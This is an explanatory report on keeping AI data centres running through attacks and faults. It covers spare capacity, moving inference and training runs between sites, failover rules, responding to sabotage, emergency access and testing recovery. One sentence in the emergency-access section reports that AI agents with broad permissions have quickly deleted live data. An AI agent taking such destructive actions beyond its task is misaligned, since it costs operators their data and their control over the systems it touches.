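Many small sites make spare capacity cheaper, if one attack can't reach them all. The UAE is considering replacing the single 26-square-kilometre site of its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus with a network of data centres across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), which cites Reuters. The first gigawatt, already under construction, would stay where it is.

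Idle accelerators are hard to justify on cost alone. An operator who leaves a third of its capacity unused gives up a third of its possible output every day, in order to avoid losing a third on the rare days when a zone is down. If the three zones together are worth $100,000 an hour (an assumption), the idle third costs

$100,000 × 8,760 ÷ 3 = $292 million a year.

Losing one fully used zone for 200 days would cost $160 million. At that cost, the spare capacity would not pay for itself even if somebody destroyed a zone every year. It makes sense only if some of the output is worth far more than the machine time that produces it, as it is for a hospital. The shortage of accelerators makes spare capacity even harder to justify, because customers are waiting to rent every idle machine.

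A cheaper solution is to fill the spare capacity with work that can be interrupted. Suppose urgent inference takes 60% of the three zones' capacity and research training takes the other 40%. All the machines are busy, but if one zone fails, the operator can stop the training and still serve every urgent request with the remaining 67% of capacity. If two fail, it can serve a little over half of them. The interrupted work needs recent checkpoints, and the machines must be able to switch jobs quickly, so the operator should practise the switch.

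Waiting until after losing a site to rent replacement capacity is risky. AWS told all its customers in the two regions to leave at about the same time, and recommended the United States, Europe and the Asia-Pacific to those who needed guidance. Those destinations can absorb the ordinary server workloads of two small regions. A developer who suddenly needs thousands of accelerators can't assume that enough will be available there, and may need a contract that reserves them in advance.

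### Moving inference

To restart inference elsewhere, an operator needs the model's weights, enough accelerators, the serving software, and the customer records and accounts the service uses. It also has to direct requests to the new address.

The weights rarely hold up recovery at a second site. At the 10 gigabits a second assumed earlier for restoring data, sending the 204 GB of weights for a model with 102 billion parameters would take under three minutes. A model with two trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, would take about 53 minutes, which is too long for an RTO of 15 minutes. The first site also can't send anything once it has lost power. The operator therefore has to store a copy at the second site beforehand and accept the extra risk of theft.

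Distance matters less for AI than for many other services. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a question and its answer together spend about 0.05 seconds in transit over a 5,000 km cable. A user who waits several seconds for a chatbot to finish an answer won't notice that delay, but it may add up to a noticeable one for a bank payment that takes dozens of messages back and forth.

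The accelerators are harder to arrange. If the second site uses a different type, engineers have to adapt the software and check that the model still gives acceptable answers, which they can hardly do in 15 minutes. Serving a small share of everyday requests from the second site solves much of this problem, because staff can see every day that the weights load and the accounts work there. This does not prove that the site could carry the full load.

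### Moving a training run

A large training run needs a comparable cluster, and few developers have a second one free. A smaller cluster can continue the run, but slowly. Suppose that *W* days of training remain, that the new cluster is a fraction *f* as fast as the old one, and that moving takes *m* days. The run finishes after *m* + *W*/*f* days if it moves, and after *R* + *W* days if it waits *R* days for repairs. Moving is faster if

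*R* > *m* + *W* × (1/*f* − 1).

If a training run has 40 days left and moving it takes 5 days, switching to a cluster half as fast is worthwhile if repairs will take more than 45 days. For a cluster a fifth as fast, the threshold is 165 days. Neither move would have been worthwhile by AWS's first estimates for the UAE outage, but the outage has lasted long enough to justify both.

The developer can continue the run on the small cluster and move it back if the original site recovers sooner than expected, so leaving the run stopped makes sense only if the small cluster has better uses.

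The move needs preparation. At the 12.7 bytes per parameter that Lablup measured, the checkpoint of a model with two trillion parameters is about 25 TB and would take 5.6 hours to send over the same link. A petabyte of training data would take more than nine days. A developer can shorten the wait by storing the next few weeks' data at the second site in advance. If the second site has a different number of accelerators, engineers must also divide the checkpoint differently, and any change in the amount of data processed per step can affect how the model learns.

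### Training across several sites

If a run already uses several sites, the loss of one might only slow it down. Developers have mostly built multi-site systems because no single site has enough power or chips, rather than for resilience.

Google trained its largest Gemini model on accelerators in multiple data centres, according to its 2023 technical report. Each group of accelerators held a copy of the model, and all the groups exchanged results at every step over Google's own network. Microsoft has since connected its Atlanta site to other large AI sites with a dedicated optical network so that the sites can work on the same job.

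Exchanging results at every step requires very fast links. If each site sends 204 GB of gradients per step and a step takes 10 seconds (an assumed time), it needs a link of at least 163 gigabits a second. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method that needs much less communication. Each group of machines trains by itself for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. Exchanging results every 500 steps would cut the required speed to about a third of a gigabit a second. In their tests, eight groups matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, and training still worked when some groups became unavailable. The largest model tested had only 400 million parameters.

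Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. Up to 14 machines on three continents worked on it at once, and machines joined and left during the run. That is encouraging for recovery, but 14 machines are a tiny fraction of a leading developer's cluster. None of these reports describes a very large run that lost an entire data centre and carried on.

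Spreading a run across several sites can also create a new single point of failure. If one site coordinates the exchanges or stores all the checkpoints, losing it stops the others. A second site that takes part in the run also cannot replace older, protected checkpoints, because altered weights would reach it too.

### Who decides to switch sites

A second site helps only if a person or program switches to it in time. On the night of 27 November 2025, cooling failed at a CyrusOne data centre near Chicago that runs the markets of CME Group, a large operator of futures exchanges. The failure disrupted trading for 11 hours. CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to switch to it because the first indications were that the problem would be brief.

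The decision was easier to criticise in hindsight. When an exchange changes sites, its customers have to reconnect, and staff have to work out which orders went through before the failure. A mistake could cost traders more than a short closure. The weakness in the decision was that it relied on an early estimate of the repair time, and AWS's estimates for the UAE show how wrong these can be.

One simple rule needs no estimate of how long the fault will last. Let *S* be the hours of outage that a switch would involve. Staff wait *S* hours, then switch if the main site is still down. If the fault ends sooner, they have avoided a needless move. If it lasts longer, the outage totals 2*S*, at most twice what they would have achieved with perfect foresight. Computer scientists call this kind of choice the ski-rental problem, after a skier deciding whether to keep renting skis or buy a pair. If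 a switch took CME 3 hours (an assumed figure), the rule would have reopened the markets after 6 hours.

The rule treats every hour of outage as equally harmful and assumes that the second site works. A reliable forecast can improve on the rule. For example, staff who can see that the roof has fallen in should not wait.

Attacks also justify moving before the site has failed. A drone strike on one zone may make a fire in the next much more likely, whereas an ordinary fire hardly changes the risk. Suppose moving early means losing one day of output, and staying until a second strike means losing 30. If the chance of a second strike is 1%, staying loses 0.3 days on average and is the better choice. At 50%, staying loses 15 days on average, so moving is better. These figures are invented, but by the same reasoning the customers who left Bahrain during those three weeks in March made the right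 choice, even though most of the region was still working when they began.

Software can switch sites much faster than people can, but it also reacts to false signals. Suppose a program checks the main site every minute and wrongly reports that it is down once in 100,000 checks. With 525,600 minutes in a year, it would order about five needless moves a year. If the operator loses two hours to each, it loses over ten hours a year, nearly as much as CME lost in its outage. Requiring two independent monitors to both report an outage would make false moves extremely rare, provided that the monitors don't share a network link.

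If the link between the sites breaks, each site may treat the other as failed and start accepting changes, which leaves the operator with two conflicting sets of records. A common safeguard is a small computer at a third location. A site may act as the main one only if it can reach at least one of the other two locations, so a site that loses contact with both has to stop.

A saboteur could also trigger a switch, either to push work onto a standby site that is already compromised or to keep the service moving back and forth. Operators can limit this by letting software make one move and requiring a person to approve the next. The people who approve moves need deputies and a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the failed site.

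| What moves | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New inference requests | Software | Easy to reverse, and users notice within minutes |
| Live customer records | The engineer on duty, with a fixed deadline | A mistaken move can create conflicting records |
| A training run | A manager, after an estimate of the damage | Moving is slow and displaces other work |
| Anything returning to the original site | A person, after an inspection | A site can look healthy before it is |

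Signals of recovery can be false too. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), another automated copy of AWS's messages, shows the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April. Nine days later, AWS announced that the region was unavailable and would need several more months. In September, MongoDB marked its own incident as resolved to tidy its status page, but wrote in the same notice that the problem was continuing. A program that read only the word "resolved" could have sent work back to a region that was still down.

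### Repairing the site

Moving the work gives the operator time for repairs, and how long they take often depends on one late delivery. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait for a power transformer in the United States at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. Waits for generators, cooling plant and accelerators vary so much by size, maker and customer that an operator needs written quotes for its own equipment. It should renew them regularly because of the shortages Uptime has described. A cloud company that already has large orders for accelerators can divert some of them to a damaged site, but a small developer may have to join the end of the queue.

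If staff order everything on the same day, the item that takes longest to arrive determines when the site can reopen. The following example uses the transformer figure above; its other figures are assumptions, including the 12 weeks to install and test the equipment after the last delivery.

| Equipment | Wait |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 128 weeks |
| Generators | 80 weeks |
| Cooling plant | 45 weeks |
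| Accelerators | 40 weeks |

The repair takes 128 + 12 = 140 weeks. A spare transformer reduces this to 92 weeks, and adding spare generators reduces it to 57. But an operator who buys only the spare generators still waits 140 weeks. Operators should buy spares in order of waiting time, longest first, even if an item with a shorter wait is cheaper or breaks more often. Operators may also avoid some of the wait if the site can partly reopen. A facility with two transformers could run half its machines on one if the other were destroyed.

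EnterpriseAM mentions stocks of spare parts as one way for Gulf data centres to recover quickly. Building projects in the region already face delays, partly because so many data centres are being built worldwide and partly because the Strait of Hormuz is closed. A supplier's usual delivery time may depend on a shipping route that the same conflict has closed, so at least some spares should be stored in the country, but away from the building they are meant to repair.

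Owners can share the cost. Suppose ten sites each have a 2% chance a year of losing a transformer, independently of one another. The chance that two or more lose one in the same year is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 1.6%,

so a single shared spare would be enough in more than 98 years out of 100. American electricity companies have had an arrangement of this kind since 2006, the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which they created in case of terrorist attacks. The calculation is too optimistic for a campaign like Iran's, which damaged three sites within a day. Sharing also requires the sites to use the same voltages and sizes, and the members must agree in advance who comes first. They need a transport plan as well, since the largest transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes.

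Spare accelerators are poorly suited to warehouse storage because they are expensive and soon become outdated. It is better to use them in another cluster for jobs that can be interrupted, and to agree in advance which machines the company would reassign if it lost a site.

Parts are of no use until people can enter the building. AWS said that even its estimate of a day depended on repairing the cooling and power systems, coordinating with local authorities, and carefully assessing whether its staff would be safe. After an attack, specialists may have to check the structure and search for unexploded weapons, and investigators may want to preserve the evidence. Electricians then have to confirm that wet equipment is safe before anyone turns the power on. An operator can prepare by giving the fire service current drawings, arranging for a structural engineer to come at short notice, and keeping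 equipment lists off site.

The first crew to enter should usually rescue data before repairing machines, because drives are small enough to carry out and a second strike may follow. Reading the drives requires decryption keys from outside the building, and the crew has to guard the drives against theft after removing them. Crews may refuse to go while attacks continue, or their insurers may forbid it. Fighting in the Gulf has continued intermittently since the spring, so a contract promising a technician within four hours is of little use there unless it covers work in a war zone.

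## Restoring operations while an attacker may remain

Staff who find a wiped server or a stopped pump may not know whether somebody attacked the facility, as they would after a bombing, or whether an intruder can still watch and undo their repairs. They have to start repairs before they can find out.

Two NIST guides cover this situation for computer systems. *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski et al., 2016) explains how to plan a recovery, and *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025) covers how to handle a whole incident. For physical plant, the closest equivalent is guidance on isolating vital systems, which CISA (2026) and the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) published in July with the FBI and other partners. None of this advice is specific to AI data centres,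 so their operators have to adapt it.

### The order of decisions

Once staff suspect sabotage, the decisions come in this order:

1. Make people and plant safe. Staff leave dangerous areas and cut power to chips that have lost their coolant.
2. Stop further loss. They disconnect the affected systems so that the damage cannot spread.
3. Protect the remaining recovery copies. They pause automatic deletion, block accounts that could delete backups, and take at least one copy offline.
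4. Preserve evidence. They keep logs and suspect machines, and write down everything they do.
5. Find the last known-good point. Investigators estimate when the tampering began and choose copies from before then.
6. Restore in stages. Staff check each system before anything else depends on it, starting with clean installation media and new administrator accounts.
7. Watch for a second attack, including after normal work has resumed.

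The first four steps may take only minutes, and several people can work on them at once. The order matters when two steps conflict. For example, investigators prefer to keep a suspect server running, because cutting the power erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of the intruder. But if the hall has lost its coolant, staff should cut the power anyway.

Stopping the loss can also conflict with finding out what the intruder has done. Bartock and colleagues warn that starting recovery too early may alert intruders, who then change their methods and become harder to find. But Nelson and colleagues point out that intruders may break into more systems while staff watch them. A saboteur who has begun wiping servers already expects a reaction, so staff should disconnect the servers at once. Watching makes sense only if the intruder has done no damage yet. Even then, staff should first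 put a copy of the important data out of the intruder's reach, and watch for only a fixed number of hours. In either case, they should discuss their plans in person or by phone, since a skilled intruder may be reading their email.

ASD's ACSC recommends disconnecting in steps. In its example, an imaginary electricity company first blocks remote workers from its plant network, then blocks remote access from its own premises, then cuts every link between plant and office systems. If the threat grows, it cuts the less important links between plant networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each step. The early steps disrupt an AI facility little, so it can take them on suspicion alone.

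Isolation is most reliable when it is physical. If staff separate two networks only by changing settings, an intruder who controls the management plane can change the settings back. ASD's ACSC accepts such settings only as a temporary measure and advises operators to keep testing whether the isolated networks can reach each other.

Recovery copies are at particular risk when staff begin to use them. If staff connect the facility's only clean backup to a network where the intruder still has an account, they may lose it. They should first duplicate it on an isolated machine, check the duplicate for tampering and corruption, and restore from that.

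Keeping evidence costs less than managers may fear. Setting aside 50 suspect servers out of 5,000 for 20 days costs

0.01 × 20 = 0.2 facility-days.

Staff also need to record their own actions, or investigators may mistake a repair for tampering. One option that Nelson and colleagues mention is a paper logbook, which an intruder cannot edit remotely.

Bartock and colleagues say that before the main restoration work begins, investigators should know roughly what the intruder wanted, or have an expert confirm that the aim is not apparent. They should also be highly confident that they know how the intruder keeps access, or that the intruder does not plan to stay. Investigators can keep looking for the original cause during the restoration.

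Knowing the intruder's aim helps staff decide what to guard next. A thief may be finished after stealing the model weights, but an attacker who wants to delay a project has good reason to attack the restoration too, as the attackers in Kyiv may have planned to do.

Nelson and colleagues say that it may be necessary to replace the hardware of every compromised system if a highly skilled intruder's methods remain partly unknown. Few AI developers could do that, because accelerators take so long to arrive. A more realistic plan is to replace the management servers, which staff can buy relatively quickly, and to restore the accelerators' firmware from authentic copies and monitor the accelerators closely afterwards.

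According to Bartock and colleagues, attackers often return to the same system or use a similar method elsewhere in the organisation. A company with a dozen nearly identical data centres should therefore strengthen the other eleven while it restores the one that was attacked.

### Telling sabotage from a fault

A single generator that fails to start is usually just faulty. Two simultaneous failures deserve more suspicion. In the earlier example of two power paths, both failed by coincidence about once in 10,000 occasions, and a single act disabled both about 10 times in 10,000. If both paths have failed, the chance that a single act was responsible is

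0.001 ÷ 0.0011 ≈ 91%.

A shared cause can also be accidental, such as dirty fuel or a faulty update, so staff should find out what the two paths share and who last changed it.

Other clues help too:

| Clue | More typical of a fault | More typical of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | One part, often an old one | A system together with its backup or alarms |
| What happened just before | Planned work or an update | A login or visit that nobody can explain |
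| Records | Logs and sensors agree | Logs are missing, or independent sensors disagree |
| After the repair | The problem stays fixed | It returns or appears elsewhere |

Each of these clues can mislead. Facebook's accidental outage in 2021 looked like sabotage by the first clue, because the emergency network failed along with the normal one. A saboteur can also wait for planned maintenance so that the damage looks like a technician's error.

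Nelson and colleagues recommend combining information from several sources, and monitoring doors and outside contractors as well as computers. Comparing these records is most useful when different people control them, because a saboteur who can edit the login records may be unable to change the door log or the readings from a separately wired temperature sensor.

Since the answer may take days, the first response should be safe whether the cause was a fault or sabotage.

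| Possible first action | If it was a fault | If it was sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power to racks without coolant | Saves the chips | Saves the chips |
| Pause automatic deletion of copies | Uses some extra storage | Keeps clean copies |
| Keep the failed part | Helps engineers find the defect | Preserves evidence |
| Move all work to the standby | Restores service quickly | May move it to a system the saboteur has prepared |
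| Wipe and reinstall the servers | Restores them quickly | Destroys evidence, and the intruder may return |

Staff can cut the power, pause deletion and keep the part without knowing the cause. Before they move work to a standby or wipe servers, somebody should at least inspect the standby and save the logs. If the cause was a fault, this costs perhaps an hour. (A UPS has to take over at once, so the delay can apply only to switches that people make.)

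### Speed against assurance

Suppose staff can restart a facility today, or first spend 3 days making sure that the intruder has gone. If they skip the check, there is a 30% chance of a renewed compromise that costs 20 days. Skipping then costs on average

0.3 × 20 = 6 days,

so checking is cheaper by 3 days. The two choices cost the same when

chance of renewed compromise = days of checking ÷ days lost to a renewed compromise = 3 ÷ 20 = 15%.

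If the chance of a renewed compromise is below 15%, restarting at once is cheaper on average. These figures are assumptions, and nobody can measure that chance during a real incident, but judging whether it is above or below 15% is easier than estimating it exactly. Bartock and colleagues say that a recovery is very likely to be ineffective or inefficient if investigators have not established the intruder's aim and means of access. They give no percentage, but a figure below 15% would be hard to argue for in that situation.

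The break-even chance varies a lot with the times involved:

| Time for checking | If a renewed compromise costs 10 days | If it costs 20 days | If it costs 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 3 days | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 7 days | 70% | 35% | 12% |

A facility that has already used its spare parts or lost most of its backups would take longer to recover from another attack. It should therefore check whether the attacker is still present, even when another attack seems unlikely.

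So far the calculation assumes that checking always works. Suppose instead that each day of checking halves the remaining chance of a renewed compromise. After *n* days of checking, the expected loss is

*n* + 6 × 0.5ⁿ days.

This comes to 6 days without any checking, 4 after one day of checking, 3.5 after two and 3.75 after three. Two days is best, because a third adds more time than it saves. Staff should start with the checks most likely to find something, such as looking for unknown administrator accounts.

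Averages are a poor guide when a renewed attack could injure someone or destroy the last clean copy of irreplaceable data. In those cases, staff should finish the checks that protect the people or data at risk, whatever losses the delay causes.

Idle accelerators make it harder to wait. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the opportunity cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery. At $100,000 an hour, three days of checking cost $7.2 million, and managers can see that cost as it accumulates. Skipping the check costs $14.4 million on average, but managers see a loss only if the intruder returns. With a 30% chance of a renewed compromise, skipping the check causes no loss seven times in ten, so a manager who skips it once without harm may conclude that checks are a waste of money.

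The managers' impatience is partly justified, because a saboteur can also exploit caution. If a faked sign of intrusion can stop a facility for 3 days, one fake a month would stop it for 36 days a year. The best answer is to make checks faster. Some of the idle accelerators can run the checks that need computing power, such as testing suspect chips and repeating sampled training steps. Staff should run these on servers they have already cleaned and isolated.

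### Who can hold a restart

The person responsible for lost computing time should not decide alone when to restart. Bartock and colleagues advise organisations to write down the conditions for starting a recovery and to name at least two managers who may activate the plan. They add that the decision may belong to the incident response team, the head of security or the business owners rather than the people doing the repairs.

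Rules on who can stop a restart need to be equally clear. One workable arrangement is to require the head of operations, the lead investigator and the engineer responsible for plant safety to all agree to the restart, so that any of them can hold it. Each has a deputy.

A security hold on restoration should have a time limit, because investigators don't bear the consequences of waiting and an insider could use a hold to prolong the outage. The investigator should state which question is still open, such as whether the backups predate the intrusion, and the hold should lapse after perhaps 12 hours unless the investigator renews it. A senior executive could overrule the hold in writing after seeing estimates of the harm from keeping it and from lifting it.

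A plant-safety hold should last until a qualified engineer has confirmed that the protective relays, leak detection and emergency shutdown work, and nobody should be able to overrule it for commercial reasons.

Managers should agree on these rules, and on a rough break-even chance, before an incident. They will find it harder to dismiss a 15% threshold during an outage if they chose it themselves six months earlier.

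### Emergency access

Repairs often require access that staff don't normally have, particularly if the directory is down. The emergency accounts recommended earlier provide that access, but they need stricter rules than ordinary accounts.

To grant access, two people open the sealed password together and assign the account to one person for one task and a fixed period. Nelson and colleagues similarly suggest time limits for emergency workarounds, with staff required to remove some within hours and others within two weeks.

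Every use of the account should alert someone other than the person using it. The log should go to a system the account cannot change, and staff can also keep a paper record.

Access should end automatically after a set time. Staff then change the password, and a second person reviews the account's activity, including whether anyone used it to create other accounts. If a technician is operating a pump or breaker when the time runs out, blocking the next login is safer than cutting off the current session.

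Access that staff forget to revoke is a serious danger after a recovery. Bartock and colleagues list undocumented administrator accounts and management tools among the ways an intruder can return to a restored system. If staff issue 40 temporary accounts during a recovery and close 95% of them on time, two are still open, and an intruder could use either one. The recovery should not officially end until somebody has confirmed that every temporary account is closed.

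The same rules should apply to outside engineers. ASD's ACSC expects operators to compete for the same suppliers and incident responders in a crisis, so a facility may have to accept help from people it has never met. A staff member should accompany them and personally run the riskiest commands. AI agents should receive no emergency access, because agents with broad permissions have quickly deleted live data. They can still read copies of logs and suggest repairs to a person.

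### Running at reduced capacity

A facility can often resume some work long before it has fully recovered. ASD's ACSC advises operators to identify their most critical customers, decide how much service those customers need, and find the smallest set of systems that can provide it. Reduced operation may have to last a long time. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to plan for working in isolation "for weeks to months". CISA also tells them to assume that in a conflict their outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will have some access to the plant network.

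Suppose sabotage leaves a 100-megawatt facility able to cool only 40 megawatts safely. With assumed needs, the operator might divide the power as follows:

| Order | Function | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety systems and monitoring | 2 MW |
| 2 | Accounts, management servers and storage | 5 MW |
| 3 | Inference for hospitals and other critical customers | 12 MW |
| 4 | Checks on machines and checkpoints | 6 MW |
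| 5 | Other inference | 10 MW |
| 6 | Training | None yet |
| | Reserve for another failure | 5 MW |

Safety systems should return before the workloads because liquid-cooled chips can overheat before anyone has time to react. Monitoring should also return early. If an intruder comes back while nobody is recording events, investigators cannot tell which systems the intruder touched, and staff may have to distrust everything they have restored. The intruder may also have altered the monitoring, so staff can test it by triggering a harmless alarm and checking whether it appears.

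Returning in stages also makes checking cheaper. Suppose staff check a third of the machines each day and put them back to work that evening. Over the three days, the facility loses

1 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 2 facility-days

instead of 3, and the break-even chance falls from 15% to 10%. Staff have to keep the checked machines separate from the rest. This works well for inference, but a training run that needs every machine still has to wait three days.

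Inference is much harder to isolate than training, because customers reach it over the internet. A training run could continue for weeks without an outside connection if its data and code are on site. ASD's ACSC accepts that organisations relying on internet-facing services may be unable to isolate themselves completely. It advises them to strengthen the boundary around their plant network and to be able to rebuild vital systems quickly. An AI facility can therefore isolate its power and cooling controls while inference stays online. Staff must then be able to manage the UPS, generators, cooling and physical security from inside the isolated network.

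Isolation also means more manual work. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* recommends that operators maintain the ability to run their plant by hand. A facility that usually has two technicians on a night shift may need several more to read gauges and operate valves, and they will need relief if the isolation lasts for months.

Contract and licensing terms could also prevent isolation or recovery, and CISA has asked suppliers to identify such terms, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. For example, a cooling controller that must contact its maker every 30 days to renew its licence might fail in the second month of isolation. Lablup's expired GPU licences show that accelerators can fail this way even without an attack.

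An isolated network becomes riskier over time. ASD's ACSC warns that systems on the network miss security updates, that outsiders can see less of what is happening there, and that staff may bring in malware on the drives they use to transfer data. Before reconnecting the network, staff should install the missing updates and scan the systems again. They should then reopen one link at a time, so that they know which link to close if the trouble returns.

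## Testing recovery and judging the evidence

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted its main database. GitLab had five ways of copying or backing up the data, and by its own account none of them was working reliably. A software mismatch had made the regular backups fail, and the emails that should have warned staff never arrived. The company recovered most of the data from a copy an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier, and the site was down for about 18 hours. Trying to restore a regular backup beforehand would have revealed the problem at once.

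### Six kinds of test

The tests below run from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it shows | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan | Missing steps, outdated names, circular dependencies | A few hours | The plan may describe equipment that has since changed |
| Discussion exercise | Who decides, and what people do not know | An afternoon for a dozen people | Nobody checks whether the proposed steps would work |
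| Restoring a sample | Whether copies open, and how fast | Hours on a spare machine | Staff may pick an easy sample |
| Switching a live system | Whether the standby can carry the real load | The risk of causing an outage | Staff are ready for it, and it is short |
| Rebuilding from nothing | Hidden dependencies | Days on many machines | A small rebuild may miss bottlenecks |
| Acting as the saboteur | Whether somebody can defeat recovery on purpose | Weeks of specialist work | One team's failure says little about a state |

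It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, such as reading through the plan. A read-through can reveal that the plan relies on a technician who has left, without the risk of a live switch. The best reader is someone who did not write the plan and has the dependency map to check it against.

In a discussion exercise, a facilitator describes an incident and adds complications while the people who would carry out the recovery talk through their response. The exercise is good at exposing disputes, such as whether the head of operations can overrule a security hold. But if an engineer says "I would restore the directory", the group accepts the answer without testing it. The facilitator can make the exercise harder by declaring that the most knowledgeable person in the room is unreachable.

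Restoring a sample of backups shows whether those backups work, but a small sample can easily miss bad ones. Suppose 2% of a facility's backups are unusable. If staff restore a random sample of 20, the chance of finding a bad one is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%. They would need to restore about 150 for a 95% chance. Staff should also use the restored data, for example by resuming training from a checkpoint for a few steps, because a file can open normally and still be incomplete.

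The time for one restore can mislead too. If a server takes 30 minutes to restore and the backup system can feed ten servers at once (both assumed), then 5,000 servers take

5,000 ÷ 10 × 0.5 = 250 hours,

although the test report says half an hour.

A live switch moves real work to the standby, as Meta did when it cut the power to large working regions. It can reveal overloads that appear only when everything restarts together, but it can also cause an outage. If a switch has a 2% chance of stopping a $100,000-an-hour cluster for 5 hours, each test costs $10,000 on average. That is much less than the same fault would cost if it were discovered at 3 a.m. with two people on site. The most common weakness of these tests is that they end too soon. A generator that runs well for an hour may still fail on the second day because its filters clog or a fuel delivery doesn't arrive.

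In a rebuild from nothing, staff get empty machines, offline installation media and no access to the old network. They then discover dependencies that everyone forgot, such as a licence server or a password stored only in the directory they are trying to rebuild. An operator who sets aside 100 of 5,000 servers for four days loses 0.08 facility-days, or $192,000 at the same hourly rate. The result may still be too optimistic, because a test on a few machines can miss a bottleneck, as it did at Lablup.

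### Acting as the saboteur

In the strongest test, a team tries to make recovery fail while most staff believe the attack is real. Managers and the team first agree in writing what the team may touch. Fire protection, emergency shutdown and the cooling of live machines should be off limits. Where a real attacker would destroy something, the team instead leaves a harmless mark, such as a small file in the backup store, to prove it got there. One person on duty knows about the exercise, can stop it at any moment, and can tell colleagues whether the exercise caused an alarm. Afterwards the team removes its accounts and tools, and someone else checks that they are gone.

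These exercises tend to find weaknesses. American Security Project reports that CISA's own teams have repeatedly found exploitable ones in operational technology. An exercise can also give an operator a rough estimate of how long an intrusion would go undetected. If the team has access to the backup system for three weeks before anyone notices, a two-week retention window is too short.

A team that fails provides weaker evidence. Thiergart and colleagues consider attackers comparable to 1,000 people working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. Five testers working for six weeks put in 30 person-weeks, while a state's 1,000 people working for two years would put in 104,000, about 3,500 times as much. The testers may also have been forbidden to do what a real saboteur would try first, so an assessor should read the agreed limits before the result.

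### The rule of three

Operators often offer a record of successful tests as evidence that recovery works. If *n* tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, an estimate known as the rule of three.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If each test fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* tests all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

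(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate they still allow |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% |

Thirty successful starts of a generator are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. At one start a month, 30 starts take two and a half years to collect, and 300 take 25 years. An operator with ten similar generators could collect 300 in two and a half years by pooling their results. Pooling is reasonable for faults that affect one generator at a time, but if all ten share a tank of bad fuel, their ten starts are closer to one test than to ten.

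One failure in 30 starts raises the upper limit of the estimate from about 10% to about 15%. Operators sometimes repair the fault and begin counting again from zero. This is reasonable if the repair removed the cause, but after several such resets the assessor should count all the failures.

### Why a clean record says little about sabotage

The rule assumes that a real emergency resembles the tests. Accidents mostly satisfy this, because a power cut doesn't care which generator is weakest. A saboteur does. The chance that a recovery path fails when the facility needs it has two parts:

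chance of failure = (1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *q*,

where *s* is the chance that somebody has interfered with the path, *p* is its ordinary failure rate and *q* is its failure rate after interference. Routine tests estimate only *p*. Suppose a thousand clean tests have brought *p* down to at most 0.3%, while *s* is 5% and *q* is 90%. The chance of failure is then

0.95 × 0.003 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 4.8%.

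Even if more tests proved that *p* was zero, the result would only fall to 4.5%. Halving the chance of interference would lower it to about 2.5%. (The values of *s* and *q* are assumptions.)

Passing these tests is also weak evidence that no one has already interfered, because a saboteur can wait until after a test or make a change that takes effect only in a real outage. Tests do catch cruder damage, such as a drained battery, if they are run while the damage is present, so unpredictable timing helps. Suppose a saboteur needs a generator to stay broken for seven days. If the test is always on the first of the month, the saboteur can start on the second and finish before the next test. If staff instead test on random days, with a 1 in 30 chance each day, there is a 21% chance of a test within those seven days. The random schedule costs no more, but staff would still usually miss the damage.

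### Evidence to ask for

An assessor with only a few days to judge a facility cannot repeat all these tests, but can ask for records and watch a few tests in person.

| Evidence to ask for | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Date, duration and result of the last restore of each important function | Nobody has ever timed one |
| A backup that the assessor picks, opened while they watch | Staff know that the copies exist but have never opened one |
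| The system's own list of accounts that can delete copies or shorten their retention | One account can delete the live data and every copy |
| Records of drills, with a note of who knew beforehand | Every drill was announced in advance |
| All failed tests, and the repairs that followed | No failures at all, or the same fault year after year |
| Generator runs under full load, and fuel contracts | Engines run for ten minutes with nothing connected |
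| The routes of power and fibre lines | Both lines run through the same trench |
| Locations of spare parts, and current delivery times | The spares are next to the equipment they would replace |
| The names of people who could lead a recovery tonight | There is only one |

A facility where one account can delete everything has failed, however good its other records look. Most other warning signs call for more questions. For example, an operator should announce its first live switch in advance for safety, and advance notice becomes a bad sign only if everyone is still told about the tenth.

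The assessor should choose which backups to sample and which staff to speak to, since operators tend to present their best backup and their best engineer. Talking to the night shift is often more informative than watching the operator's presentation. The assessor should also check permissions in the system itself, because the organisation chart may show separate backup administrators whose passwords the ordinary administrators can reset.

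The fibre and power lines outside a facility's fence are easy to forget. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that fibre, power lines and roads often share the same corridors, so one event can cut them together. A data centre whose fibre links are cut cannot serve customers even if its generators work.

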